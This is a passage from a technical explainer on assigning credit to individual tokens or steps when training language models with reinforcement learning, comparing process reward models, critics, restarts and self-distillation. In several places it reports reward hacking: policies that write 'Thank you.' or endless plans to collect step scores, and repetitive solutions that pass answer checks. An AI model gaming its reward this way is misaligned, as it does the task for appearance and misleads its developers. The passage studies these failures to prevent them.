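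The evidence on factual reasoning is more relevant to the step checks. FSPO raised the score on the hallucination test from 48.0% to 83.0%, and the curves again show it ahead of GRPO. An original proof or calculation, though, usually has no document to check each step against. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) argues that methods like FSPO depend largely on external knowledge to find errors, and proposes checking whether the policy's reasoning steps are consistent with each other.

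### What happens when step scores add up

CAPO's marks can only lower a reward, while a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, can also give positive scores. If the training program adds up the step scores, the policy can offset a wrong step by writing more steps that score well.

PURE, the method proposed in *Stop Summation*, uses the minimum-form return instead. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the step scores and $w$ the step with the lowest score. The two kinds of return are:

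$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_n \qquad\qquad G_t^{\text{min}} = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Suppose a process reward model gives the three steps of the faulty coat solution these scores:

| Step | Score | Return, sum | Return, minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Plan | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| 2. Wrong sale price | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
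| 3. Tax on the wrong price | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |

Before any baseline is subtracted, summing the step scores rewards the plan and penalizes the attempt to calculate. A second planning step worth +0.9 would raise the solution's total from 0.4 to 1.3. Ten such steps would total 9 without ever reaching an answer, compared with 2.7 for three correct steps scored 0.9 each.

Taking the minimum step score keeps the faulty solution at −0.8 however many plans the policy adds. Step 3 isn't penalized for the error it inherits, but it also wouldn't be penalized for a milder error of its own. A correct solution and an endless plan both have a minimum of 0.9, so the policy has no reason to finish the problem unless the reward also includes an answer check.

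PURE produces the minimum by reweighting the scores, so the rest of the training code can still add them up:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

At the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, the wrong sale price would get more than 99.99% of the weight, and the other two scores would shrink to almost nothing.

Inaccurate scores are another reason to avoid sums. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, points out that adding imperfect step scores amplifies their errors. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that taking the minimum score stops a few high scores from making up for a mistake.

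### Minimum, sum and answer rewards in practice

The PURE experiments used a process reward model trained on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled the steps of maths solutions. The model had an average F1 of 57.5 out of 100 on a test of finding the first wrong step. This was slightly above the previous best, so even a leading model made many mistakes. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

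| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No RL | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answer check only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores only, minimum | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, plus answer checks on 10% of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed scores collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the model's average was around 30, well below the untrained model's. Answer checks on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent this.

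With the minimum, step scores alone did about as well as answer checks alone. Adding answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems to the step scores did better than either for all three policies. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 4.5 of the 5 points gained over answer checks alone come from AMC 2023, where the policy solved 33 of 40 problems instead of 24. The other two policies gained less, but no single benchmark accounts for most of either policy's gain.

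The runs with step scores reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many training steps as the runs with answer checks alone. This is good evidence of better sample efficiency, although the count does not include the human labels or the computation needed to run the process reward model.

The results in the table come from the best saved version of each policy, so they don't show a later failure. In the run with step scores alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy dropped sharply at training step 270 while the step scores kept rising. The "Thank you." replies described earlier are an example of this kind of failure. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can score "Thank you." as a harmless first step even though no solution follows. CAPO's critic processes the finished text and could flag the missing solution. Even if it didn't, the answer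 check would give the reply 0.

Answer checks also miss some bad solutions. In another run, with the step scores doubled, the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, the process reward model had not been trained on such repetition, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Why DeepSeek set process reward models aside

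DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps, early in the R1 project and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, lists DeepSeek's reasons. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. A process reward model also "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and has to be retrained.

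*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also reports reward hacking and worse performance on complex reasoning with a reward model for helpfulness. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, an earlier model in the same project, using only rules that checked the answer and its format.

PURE's failure at step 270 supports DeepSeek's view of process rewards used on their own. But the results with answers for a tenth of the problems suggest that DeepSeek's "inevitably" is too strong when a policy also has to get answers right. CAPO avoids some of the other difficulties DeepSeek describes by splitting solutions at line breaks and prompting a general model without special training, but it still depends on that model to judge the steps correctly.

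### Locating the difference without a critic

A GRPO group often contains both right and wrong solutions to the same problem, and comparing them can suggest where the wrong ones erred. In *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) compare the solutions using the policy's activations. Their method, SHEAR, needs no critic or step-level labels.

SHEAR cuts each solution into overlapping spans, which were 100 tokens long in the paper's preliminary tests. The activations in a span form a cloud of points, one per token. For each span in a wrong solution, the program finds the most similar span in any of the right solutions and measures the Wasserstein distance between the two clouds, which is the least average movement needed to turn one into the other. It does the same for right solutions, comparing them with the wrong ones. Each token's advantage is then:

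$$\tilde{A}_t = A\,\frac{d_t}{\bar{n}}$$

$A$ is GRPO's advantage for the whole solution, $d_t$ is the largest distance among the spans that contain the token, and $\bar{n}$ is the average length of the activation vectors in the group. A span in a wrong solution therefore gets a larger penalty if it resembles nothing in the correct solutions.

To test whether distance indicates bad reasoning, Chen and colleagues cut solutions off at various points and had the policy finish each partial solution 16 times. Distance tended to rise where the success rate fell from one point to the next (a moderate correlation of −0.42). But the average distance was only about 12% higher in the last quarter of positions than in the first (0.75 versus 0.67), so SHEAR may often shift weight between early and late tokens only slightly.

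SHEAR also handles inherited errors differently from CAPO. Its theory assumes that after a solution goes wrong, its activations stay different from those of correct solutions, so steps 2 and 3 of the coat solution would both get larger penalties. When a group contains only wrong solutions, SHEAR has no correct ones to compare them with and falls back on GRPO, which gives them all an advantage of zero.

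VinePPO, another method without a critic, estimates the value of each point in a solution by having the policy complete the solution from there many times and averaging the results, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* explains. This directly measures how much a step raised or lowered the chance of success, but Xie and colleagues object that it takes a huge amount of computation.

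### Do step scores still beat answer rewards?

Chen and colleagues also compared SHEAR with two methods that use a process reward model. One adjusts GRPO's advantages with the step scores, and the other is PURE. The numbers are average accuracy on five maths benchmarks over three runs.

| Policy | GRPO | Advantages adjusted by step scores | PURE | SHEAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 51.2 |
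| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.7 | 25.1 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.4 | 41.2 | 37.4 | 46.9 |

PURE did worse than GRPO on all three policies, and on the largest one both methods with step scores lost several points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to drift, in which the policy changes during training while the process reward model stays the same and scores the new solutions less accurately. Another possible reason is that the process reward model has 7 billion parameters, half as many as the largest policy. CAPO's critic, by contrast, was at least ten times the size of its policy.

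SHEAR beats GRPO by only 1.5 or 1.6 points on each policy. On the 14B model, a simpler method that weights tokens by the policy's uncertainty scored 46.3, 0.6 points less than SHEAR. Chen and colleagues also picked the checkpoint to report from each run by its scores on the test benchmarks, which inflates every score in the table.

These results are evidence against using step scores from a small, fixed process reward model, but they don't cover a large prompted critic like CAPO's. CAPO's experiments only train policies of up to 7B parameters, and its critic could probably have solved many of the training problems. A developer training one of the strongest models may not have a much better model to mark its steps.

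## Using a located error without a fixed penalty

With a fixed penalty, every false mark teaches the policy to avoid something correct. Two newer approaches still use the critic's guess about what went wrong, but set the size and direction of the update differently. One restarts the answer at the suspected error and compares the results. The other recomputes the policy's probabilities for its own words with the critique in the prompt.

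### Starting again from the suspected error

VinePPO has to complete a solution many times from every point. A critic can cut the cost by choosing one point.

Suppose a critic marks step 2 of the £60.50 solution to the coat problem as wrong, because the policy took 25% of £80 to be £25. The program keeps step 1 and has the policy write four new continuations. Three reach £66 and get a reward of 1, and one reaches £60.50 again and gets 0. The program compares the four with each other, as GRPO does, which gives each success an advantage of +0.58 and the failure an advantage of −1.73. It applies these advantages to the new text but not to step 1.

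All four continuations share step 1, so what the policy wrote next must explain why only one of them failed. The critic's mark on step 2 only indicates that this step lowered the chance of success, while the rewards measure how much the choices from that point on matter. A fixed −1 is a crude substitute for the advantage of a particular calculation. With many continuations, the program could estimate that advantage by subtracting the average reward of all continuations from the average reward of those that begin with the calculation.

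Four continuations give only a rough estimate, and the comparison doesn't separate good from bad words within a continuation. A continuation that gets the sale price right and then the tax wrong receives −1.73 on both steps.

If the critic wrongly marks step 1, the policy rewrites the whole solution, and the answer check still determines which versions are rewarded. The false mark uses extra computation, but step 1 gets no automatic penalty. If the critic marks step 3 instead, the wrong sale price of £55 stays in the shared beginning. All four continuations will probably reach £60.50, making every advantage zero. Restarting therefore works much better when a mark is too early than when it is too late. Any mistake in the answer check also carries over into the rewards, such as when a solution is rewarded for reaching £66 through two errors that cancel out.

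### R3L: diagnose, then retry

*R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea mainly to agents, which act over many turns. Four of the eight attempts at each task are ordinary. The policy then acts as its own critic, reading each attempt along with any error messages and writing a diagnosis that includes the turn where the problem began. If the attempt fell short, the program goes back to that turn and the policy tries again with the diagnosis in its prompt.

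Before the update, the program removes the diagnosis from the retry so the policy learns to act well without it. It also excludes the turns the retry shares with the original attempt. The remaining turns get an advantage based on the reward of the whole attempt.

In one household task, the policy had to put a keychain in a dresser. It spent 25 steps revisiting places it had already searched and never checked the armchair where the keychain was. Each of these moves was valid, so a critic would have struggled to choose one to penalise. The diagnosis was that the policy had not searched systematically from the start, and the retry finished the task in 8 steps.

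R3L's comparison is less controlled than the one in the coat example. Only the retry had the help of a diagnosis, so a better result doesn't show that the policy would do better from that turn unaided. The program also compares each reward with the average of the whole group, which includes attempts that began differently.

R3L triples positive advantages and gives a flat +3 to any attempt with the highest reward in its group, to stop failures from dominating the update. As written, the rule would also give +3 to all eight attempts in a group where they fail equally, so a developer would need to skip such groups.

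The table shows average rewards for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. ALFWorld contains household tasks, WebShop contains online shopping tasks, and the other two are maths benchmarks.

| Version | ALFWorld | WebShop | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.720 | 0.614 | 0.474 | 0.368 |
| R3L | 0.928 | 0.663 | 0.721 | 0.424 |
| Shared beginning included in the update | 0.914 | 0.649 | 0.706 | 0.410 |
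| No extra weight on successes | 0.881 | 0.646 | 0.685 | 0.391 |
| No diagnosis or retry | 0.894 | 0.628 | 0.562 | 0.389 |

Excluding the shared beginning from the update adds at most 0.015. The diagnosis is more useful for producing better attempts than for deciding which tokens to update. On ALFWorld, most of R3L's gain over GRPO remains without a diagnosis or retry, although in another experiment GRPO with extra weight on successes reached only 0.807. Plain GRPO scores 0.720 in one of the paper's tables and 0.780 in another at the same group size, so small differences aren't reliable. With the 7B policy, R3L's lead over GRPO on ALFWorld shrinks to 0.015.

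Restarting partway through saves work on long tasks. On ALFWorld, R3L used about 75 turns per sample, compared with about 114 for GRPO. On maths problems, which have few turns to skip, R3L used more turns than GRPO (13 compared with 10). Counting both generation and training, an R3L step took roughly 3% to 21% less time than a GRPO step in the four settings Shi and colleagues measured. But part of this saving comes from dropping the penalty for drifting from the starting model, which removes the need to run a second model.

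To check the diagnoses, Shi and colleagues used human judgement and DeepSeek to label where 100 failed ALFWorld attempts went wrong. Late in training, the 7B policy named a turn within one step of the label 76% of the time. Retries from those turns succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 43% from other turns. They call this link causal, but an easy task could make both the diagnosis and the retry more likely to succeed.

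A wrong diagnosis does little harm if the retry fails, because the retry then gets a low reward. If the retry succeeds anyway, the policy can learn the mistake, because R3L trains it to imitate its own diagnoses whenever the retry beat the original attempt. With the 1.5B policy at step 100, 43% of diagnoses named the right turn. Retries succeeded 71% of the time after those diagnoses and 34% of the time after the rest. By these figures, nearly two-fifths of the successful retries followed a diagnosis that named the wrong turn.

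### Located restarts against random ones

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) stays closer to the coat example. After a failed solution, a program tells the policy that its answer is wrong and prompts it for the number of the first wrong step. The policy then writes four continuations from just before that step, without a diagnosis in the prompt, and the program compares them only with each other. Four ordinary attempts from the beginning form a separate group.

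They also tested a version that restarts at a random step but is otherwise the same, which makes it a good control for whether the located error matters.

Their theory estimates how much a perfect choice of restart point would be worth. Let $p$ be the share of partial solutions where some next step would raise the expected reward by at least $\tau$. The number of samples that guarantees an improvement is then:

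$$n_{\text{random}} \ge \frac{N_0}{\tau^2 p^2} \qquad\qquad n_{\text{located}} \ge \frac{N_0}{\tau^2}$$

$N_0$ depends on factors such as the length of the solution and the number of possible steps. If $p$ is 0.1, the policy can learn little from nine out of ten random restarts. The average benefit is a tenth as large while the noise is about the same, so the program needs 100 times as many samples. But the theorem assumes a perfect test of which partial solutions have room for improvement, and the policy's own guess is far from perfect.

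Samanta and colleagues trained two policies on 400 olympiad maths problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. Located restarts gave the best result on seven benchmarks with Qwen2.5-14B and on six with OLMo-3-7B. The table shows accuracy on some of these benchmarks, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Policy and benchmark | Untrained | GRPO | Random restarts | Located restarts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
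| Qwen, olympiad maths | 26.0 | 25.0 ± 1.5 | 25.7 ± 0.9 | 25.5 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen, common sense | 65.8 | 66.1 ± 16.7 | 77.7 ± 2.3 | 80.6 ± 0.9 |
| Qwen, physics | 26.6 | 26.9 ± 6.8 | 39.8 ± 13.0 | 45.5 ± 11.8 |
| OLMo, common sense | 72.2 | 72.3 ± 0.6 | 56.9 ± 25.7 | 74.8 ± 1.0 |
| OLMo, physics | 45.4 | 42.3 ± 5.4 | 33.9 ± 12.1 | 54.5 ± 2.0 |

For Qwen, random restarts accounted for most of the gain over GRPO on common sense and physics. For OLMo, random restarts did worse than GRPO on both, and their results varied greatly between runs. Locating the error seems to help, but three runs are too few to tell how much. Oddly, no method improved Qwen on olympiad problems, the kind it trained on. Some of the gains elsewhere may come from better use of the step-by-step format rather than better reasoning.

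The coding results are clearer. On 383 programming problems, located restarts reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than GRPO, while random restarts did about as well as GRPO. Samanta and colleagues used the same problems for training and testing, with different unit tests, so the speedup measures how quickly the policy learned those problems.

The extra sampling slowed training, which took 1.5 times as long as with GRPO, partly because the continuations can't start until the policy has named a step. If "two to three times faster" refers to training steps, the method is about 1.3 to 2 times faster in elapsed time. The program processed only 8% more tokens, but that count leaves out the failed attempt that supplied the restart point.

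Samanta and colleagues checked the restart points by having Claude Opus 4.5 locate the errors too. About half of the policy's restarts came at or before the step Claude identified. At least one of the four continuations succeeded in 28.7% of those cases, compared with 16.3% when the restart came after that step.

Most restarts produced no update because all four continuations got the same reward, usually because they all failed. This happened in 65% to 88% of restart groups, depending on the training step, compared with 31% to 66% of ordinary groups. A fixed penalty would have updated the policy after each of these failures, though not necessarily in the right direction.

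### Re-scoring an answer after a critique

Restarting requires new text and a way to check the result. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, a method that doesn't need new text. Distillation normally trains one model to match the probabilities of a stronger one. In SDPO, the stronger model is the policy itself with feedback added to its prompt.

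The policy first answers a question $x$ in the usual way. The program then adds the feedback $f$ to the prompt and computes how likely the policy would now be to write each token of the same answer. The advantage of token $y_t$ is:

$$A_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that token. Suppose the policy has written that the Danube rises in the Swiss Alps, and the critique is "The source is in Germany." The probabilities might change like this:

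| Token | Without critique | With critique | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "rises" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "Swiss" | 0.40 | 0.04 | −2.30 |
| "Alps", after "Swiss" | 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| "reaches" | 0.50 | 0.52 | +0.04 |
| "Black", in place of "Swiss" | 0.60 | 0.96 | +0.47 |

Almost the whole penalty lands on "Swiss", even though the critique doesn't quote any words. "Alps" gets very little because it is still the natural word after "Swiss". A good value model would divide the penalty in much the same way, but here the program needs neither a value model nor a severity map.

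The last row concerns a word the policy didn't write. SDPO compares the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each position, so it can also raise the probability of a better word. In its basic form, it minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. At the position of "Swiss", the divergence is 0.40 × 2.30 − 0.60 × 0.47, or about 0.64. The program treats the probabilities computed with the critique as fixed targets, since it could otherwise reduce the divergence by teaching the policy to ignore critiques.

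### SDPO's results against GRPO

The main experiment used 131 contest programming problems and the Qwen3-8B model. The feedback was error messages, failed tests and, where available, a correct solution from another of the policy's attempts. Accuracy on held-out tests rose from 27.9% before training to 48.8% with SDPO, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. Each step took only a little more computation, because scoring an existing answer is much faster than writing a new one.

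Hübotter and colleagues also averaged the token advantages into a single number per answer. This version beat GRPO but did worse than the full method. So the feedback helps even when the update doesn't use the location of the error, and using the location helps further.

The kind of feedback also affects accuracy. After 60 training steps, the policy's accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with its own correct solutions alone and 48.3% with both. An error message may report that a program divided by zero without showing which decision caused it. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that SDPO got worse when it had only raw failure messages and no successful attempts. Adding a written interpretation of each failure and lessons collected from earlier failures more than made up for the loss.

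In a second set of experiments, on science questions and tool use, the only feedback was a correct solution from the same group. SDPO averaged 70.2% accuracy and GRPO averaged 66.6%. Most of this difference comes from one of the ten model-task combinations, chemistry with Olmo3-7B, where SDPO led by more than 20 points. GRPO did better in three.

SDPO depends on the policy being able to use feedback. It did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B and only slightly better with the smallest Qwen3 models. Mixing in GRPO's advantage estimates helped a 0.6-billion-parameter policy but slightly hurt stronger policies.

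A separate critic model can also write the feedback, as GPT-4o does for an SDPO baseline in *MulFeRL* (2026). *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, describes work by Kara and Ersoy in which the critic copies the correct steps of a solution and rewrites only the wrong ones. This method scored 16.11 points higher than GRPO and 5.27 points higher than showing the policy a complete reference solution.

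### When the critique misleads the policy

SDPO can work with a critic that can't locate an error exactly, because the policy's own probabilities are used to locate it. It may also reduce the penalty from a false criticism. If a critique wrongly denied that the Danube reaches the Black Sea, the probability of "Black" might fall only from 0.99 to 0.70, giving an advantage of −0.35 instead of a fixed −1.

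But if the policy follows a mistaken critique, SDPO reinforces the mistake, because the formula has no reward that could counteract it. Hübotter and colleagues illustrate their method with a request for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The policy's answer includes n, which is a natural reading of the request. After the feedback "Don't include n", the probabilities shift accordingly. This shows that the policy can follow a correction, but not that it can judge whether the correction is right. An error the critique doesn't mention will usually get little or no penalty.

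Even a correct critique can penalise the wrong words. A policy with the solution in its prompt doesn't need to check its work, so the probability of "Wait" might drop from 0.30 to 0.03. "Wait" then gets the same −2.30 as "Swiss", although it may begin a useful check. Training on this signal teaches the policy to sound certain at test time, when it no longer has the solution in its prompt.

Hübotter and colleagues regard the shorter answers as a benefit. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, and the paper's examples show GRPO repeating the same reasoning. Other researchers found harm in mathematics. *Rebellious Student* (2026) reports that SDPO's score fell to zero within 20 steps on Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without instruction training, and attributes this to the suppression of words such as "wait" and "hmm".

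*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that updating the model that supplies the target probabilities made this worse, because each more confident policy became the next target. Keeping the original model as the target worked better. In Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiments, a slowly updated target did about as well as a fixed one (49.3% versus 48.8%), so the best choice may depend on the task.

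*Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) found that a search agent often performed better with feedback in its prompt, but training did not reliably carry this improvement over to prompts without feedback. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to keep GRPO's reward and use the re-scored probabilities only to adjust each token's advantage.

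### Composer 2.5

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used a local form of self-distillation to train its released coding model, Composer 2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the training. The model was available by May 2026, when TechTalks covered it in *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (2026).

Composer's training attempts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the policy calls a tool that doesn't exist, it gets an error message and carries on, and one bad call among hundreds hardly affects the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint at that turn, such as a reminder with the list of available tools. The hint makes the wrong tool less likely and a valid one more likely. Cursor then trains the policy to match those probabilities without the hint, on that turn only, and keeps the ordinary reward for the whole attempt.

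This design limits some of SDPO's problems. A list of tools doesn't reveal the solution to the task, and the reward for the whole attempt can counteract a bad hint if following it makes the policy fail. A missing tool is also easy for a program to detect. Cursor used the same method for coding style and communication. A mistaken hint in those areas may not affect whether the code works, so the final reward is less likely to correct it.

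Cursor gives no separate results for the method. Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor, so readers can't tell from its overall improvement how much the hints contributed.

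## What happens when the critic is wrong

Every critic described so far makes mistakes. How much a mistake matters depends on what kind it is, and even more on whether the critic keeps making it.

Take the answer about the Danube again:

> The Danube rises in the Black Forest, flows through ten countries and reaches the Black Sea after about 1,850 kilometres.

Suppose the question also asked which capital cities the river passes. The answer now has two faults, since the length should be about 2,850 kilometres and there are no capitals in it. A critic could go wrong like this:

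- It marks "Black Forest", which is correct (a false mark).
- It leaves "1,850" unmarked (a missed error).
- It detects that the length is wrong but quotes "after about" (a mark in the wrong place).
- It detects that the capitals are missing and, with nothing to quote, marks "ten countries" (an omission pinned to words that are present).

When a critic correctly flags a sentence as faulty but marks the wrong words in it, it produces both a false mark and a missed error. Such misplaced marks are common. When Wang and colleagues tested their Text2Grad critic on open questions, only about a third of the phrases it marked as poor exactly matched a phrase that GPT-4o had selected.

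A misplaced mark can still help, depending on whether it falls before or after the error. If the training program adds up rewards, each token's return includes all later penalties, so without a discount, a mark on "kilometres" lowers the return of the wrong number, "1,850", as much as a mark on the number itself would. A mark on the earlier words "after about" doesn't affect that return. Restarting from the mark tends to work the other way, because a restart slightly before the error still lets the policy fix it. Methods such as BALTO, which use penalties directly as advantages, can't make up for a misplaced mark in either direction.

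### Faults with no words to mark

The novel summary from Text2Grad has the same problem as the missing capitals. GPT-4o criticized the summary for omitting the worry about rejection, but listed "first time author" and "finding a good editor" as poor. The penalty makes those phrases less likely, but it doesn't specifically train the policy to mention rejection, which is only one of many things it could write instead.

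The prompt encourages this by having GPT-4o identify important missing information while limiting the lists to phrases already in the summary. GPT-4o could have described the omission in the critique and left the list of poor phrases empty, which the prompt allows. The policy would then have received no penalty for the omission.

Penalising words that are present makes some sense in a short summary, because a minor detail may be taking up space that a missing detail needs. That argument is much weaker for a long answer, where the policy can add a sentence.

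Omissions in code are often easier to locate. In another example from Wang and colleagues, the policy had to write a function that takes two strings of brackets and checks whether joining them, in either order, gives a properly matched sequence. Its program never checked the joined strings. The critic pointed this out and quoted the loop over the first string, which stood where the missing check belonged. After an update, the policy replaced the loop and the function passed its tests. The policy trained with PPO received only a score of −2 for the whole program, and it still left out the checks after several updates. The researchers chose this single example to illustrate their method, but it suggests that marks can handle an omission if there is incorrect code in its place.

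The usual remedy for an omission is a score for the whole answer, like the one from Wu and colleagues' completeness model. Such a score can penalise the omission but doesn't show where the missing information should go. Another option is to penalise the token that ends the text, since the policy stopped too soon, but this mainly trains the policy to write more.

Self-distillation seems better suited to the problem. When the policy's prompt includes a critique mentioning the worry about rejection, the policy should give "rejected" a higher probability wherever the word would fit. SDPO can train towards that probability even though the policy never wrote the word.

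### A fairly accurate critic can make mostly false marks

Suppose 28 of 1,000 tokens are wrong, which is close to the rate Li and colleagues measured in financial answers. A critic that marks 90% of the wrong tokens and 3% of the correct ones makes about 25 true marks and 29 false ones. It labels 97% of all tokens correctly, yet more than half of its penalties fall on correct text because correct tokens far outnumber wrong ones.

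The table compares this critic with two others on the same 1,000 tokens.

| Wrong tokens found | Correct tokens marked | True marks | False marks | Share of marks that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 3% | 25 | 29 | 46% |
| 90% | 0.3% | 25 | 3 | 90% |
| 60% | 0.3% | 17 | 3 | 85% |

A policy can still learn from the critic in the top row if its mistakes are random. Let $h$ be the chance that the critic marks a wrong token and $f$ the chance that it marks a correct one, and suppose the program writes −1 directly as the advantage of each marked token. A penalty that falls with probability $f$ on every word the policy might have written cancels out on average. Only the extra penalty on wrong tokens remains:

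$$\text{average update} = (h - f) \times \text{average update with a perfect critic}$$

For the critic in the top row, $h - f$ is 0.87, so the update points in the right direction on average and is only slightly weaker than it should be.

This critic's extra penalties add noise. It penalises 54 tokens to deliver 87% of the signal that a perfect critic delivers with 28. The number of samples needed grows with the number of penalised tokens and shrinks with the square of the signal. If each penalised token adds the same amount of unrelated noise, the policy needs about 2.6 times as many samples with this critic as with a perfect one, but only about twice as many with the critic in the bottom row, which misses 40% of the errors.

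Wang and colleagues argue that a critic's precision matters more than its recall, because a reward with the wrong sign pushes the update in the wrong direction, while a missing reward only makes the update sparser. The arithmetic supports this, but the difference is fairly modest when the critic's mistakes are random. It is much larger when the critic keeps marking the same correct phrase as an error, because more samples then only repeat the mistake.

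Random false marks also do more harm when the program adds up penalties. Each correct token then lowers the total reward by 0.03 on average, so a flawless 400-token answer loses 12 points and an empty answer loses none. Adding 0.03 to every token's reward would cancel this incentive to write less, but only if the developer knew the critic's false-mark rate and that rate stayed constant during training.

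A critic can avoid many false marks by leaving doubtful text unmarked. Text2Grad's prompt for summaries permits this by allowing empty lists. When BALTO's critic can't isolate the wrong words in a false claim, however, BALTO penalises the whole claim. BALTO did much worse when it penalised whole claims every time, so leaving these cases unmarked might be the better default. But if a critic is always unsure about the same kind of error, it will then never penalise that error.

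### What random label errors did to BALTO

Li and colleagues tested the effect of a worse critic by corrupting its labels during training. In one run, they removed the penalty from a random 20% of the wrong tokens. In another, they labelled a random 20% of the supported tokens as wrong. The results are for the 8B model on FinLLM-Eval.

| Labels | Faithfulness | Informativeness | Q-Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
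| Unchanged | 92.5 | 57.9 | 53.6 |
| 20% of wrong tokens missed | 87.5 | 55.7 | 48.7 |
| 20% of supported tokens marked wrong | 76.5 | 43.4 | 33.2 |

They conclude that marking correct tokens as wrong does more damage than missing errors. That is true at equal percentages, but the percentages apply to very different numbers of tokens. In the earlier example about falling revenue, the answer had 5 wrong tokens and 50 supported ones. Missing 20% of the errors changes one label, while marking 20% of the supported tokens changes ten:

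| | Unchanged | One error missed | Ten supported tokens marked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong tokens | 5 at −1 | 4 at −1, 1 at 0 | 5 at −1 |
| Supported tokens | 50 at +0.1 | 50 at +0.08 | 10 at −1, 40 at +0.375 |
| Sum of squared advantages | 5.5 | 4.3 | 20.6 |

Because BALTO balances its rewards, the ten false marks also raise the reward on the other 40 supported tokens. The average advantage over all 50 is still +0.1, so the false marks make the update noisier without changing its average. If the noise on different tokens is unrelated, its variance grows in line with the bottom row, to nearly four times its original size.

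An answer with no errors normally gives BALTO no training signal. If the critic wrongly marks 20% of its supported tokens, those tokens get −1 and the rest get +0.25. These rewards sum to zero but still add noise to the update.

Noise alone thus seems able to explain much of the fall from 53.6 to 33.2, although clipping could also keep the false marks from cancelling out exactly. Errors that would average out over enough samples can still do serious damage in a training run of ordinary length. But the policy trained on these labels gave faithful answers 76.5% of the time, up from 34.6% before training. That's surprisingly good if two-thirds of the penalties fell on correct words, as in the revenue example.

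The test doesn't show that a single false mark is worse than a single missed error. In the revenue example, ten false marks correspond to a loss of 20.4 points and one missed error to a loss of 4.9, so a missed error might be worse. Corrupting equal numbers of labels would settle this.

A real critic's false marks also differ from the ones Li and colleagues placed at random. When a critic misjudges a claim, it marks a whole phrase. It may also misjudge similar claims in the same way each time, in which case the effects of its false marks wouldn't average out.

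### When a wrong reward helps

Some mistakes in a reward can speed up training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, treat each complete answer as a single option and study how its probability changes. In the simplest version of their theory, each answer $y$ has a score $z_y$, and a higher score means a higher probability. During training, the score changes at this rate:

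$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward used in training, and $V$ is the policy's current average reward. An answer's score rises if its reward is above average, and the scores of common answers change faster than those of rare ones.

Many reward errors hardly matter. If a bad answer's reward is wrong but still below average, the answer will usually lose probability. An error also has little effect if it applies to answers the policy almost never produces. The familiar harmful error is giving a bad answer the highest reward, which leads to reward hacking. But a reward that is merely above average can also slow training if the policy often produces the bad answer, because the policy may keep producing that answer for a long time.

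The critic's helpful errors are those that give mediocre answers too low a reward. Suppose the policy gives a full, correct answer about the Danube 1% of the time, with a true reward of 1, and a vague answer 30% of the time, with a true reward of 0.8. The rest of its answers are bad and have a true reward of −1, so the average true reward is −0.44.

| | Full answer | Vague answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
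| Rate of change with true rewards | 0.01 × 1.44 = +0.014 | 0.30 × 1.24 = +0.372 |
| Rate of change if the vague answer gets −1 | 0.01 × 1.98 = +0.020 | 0.30 × −0.02 = −0.006 |

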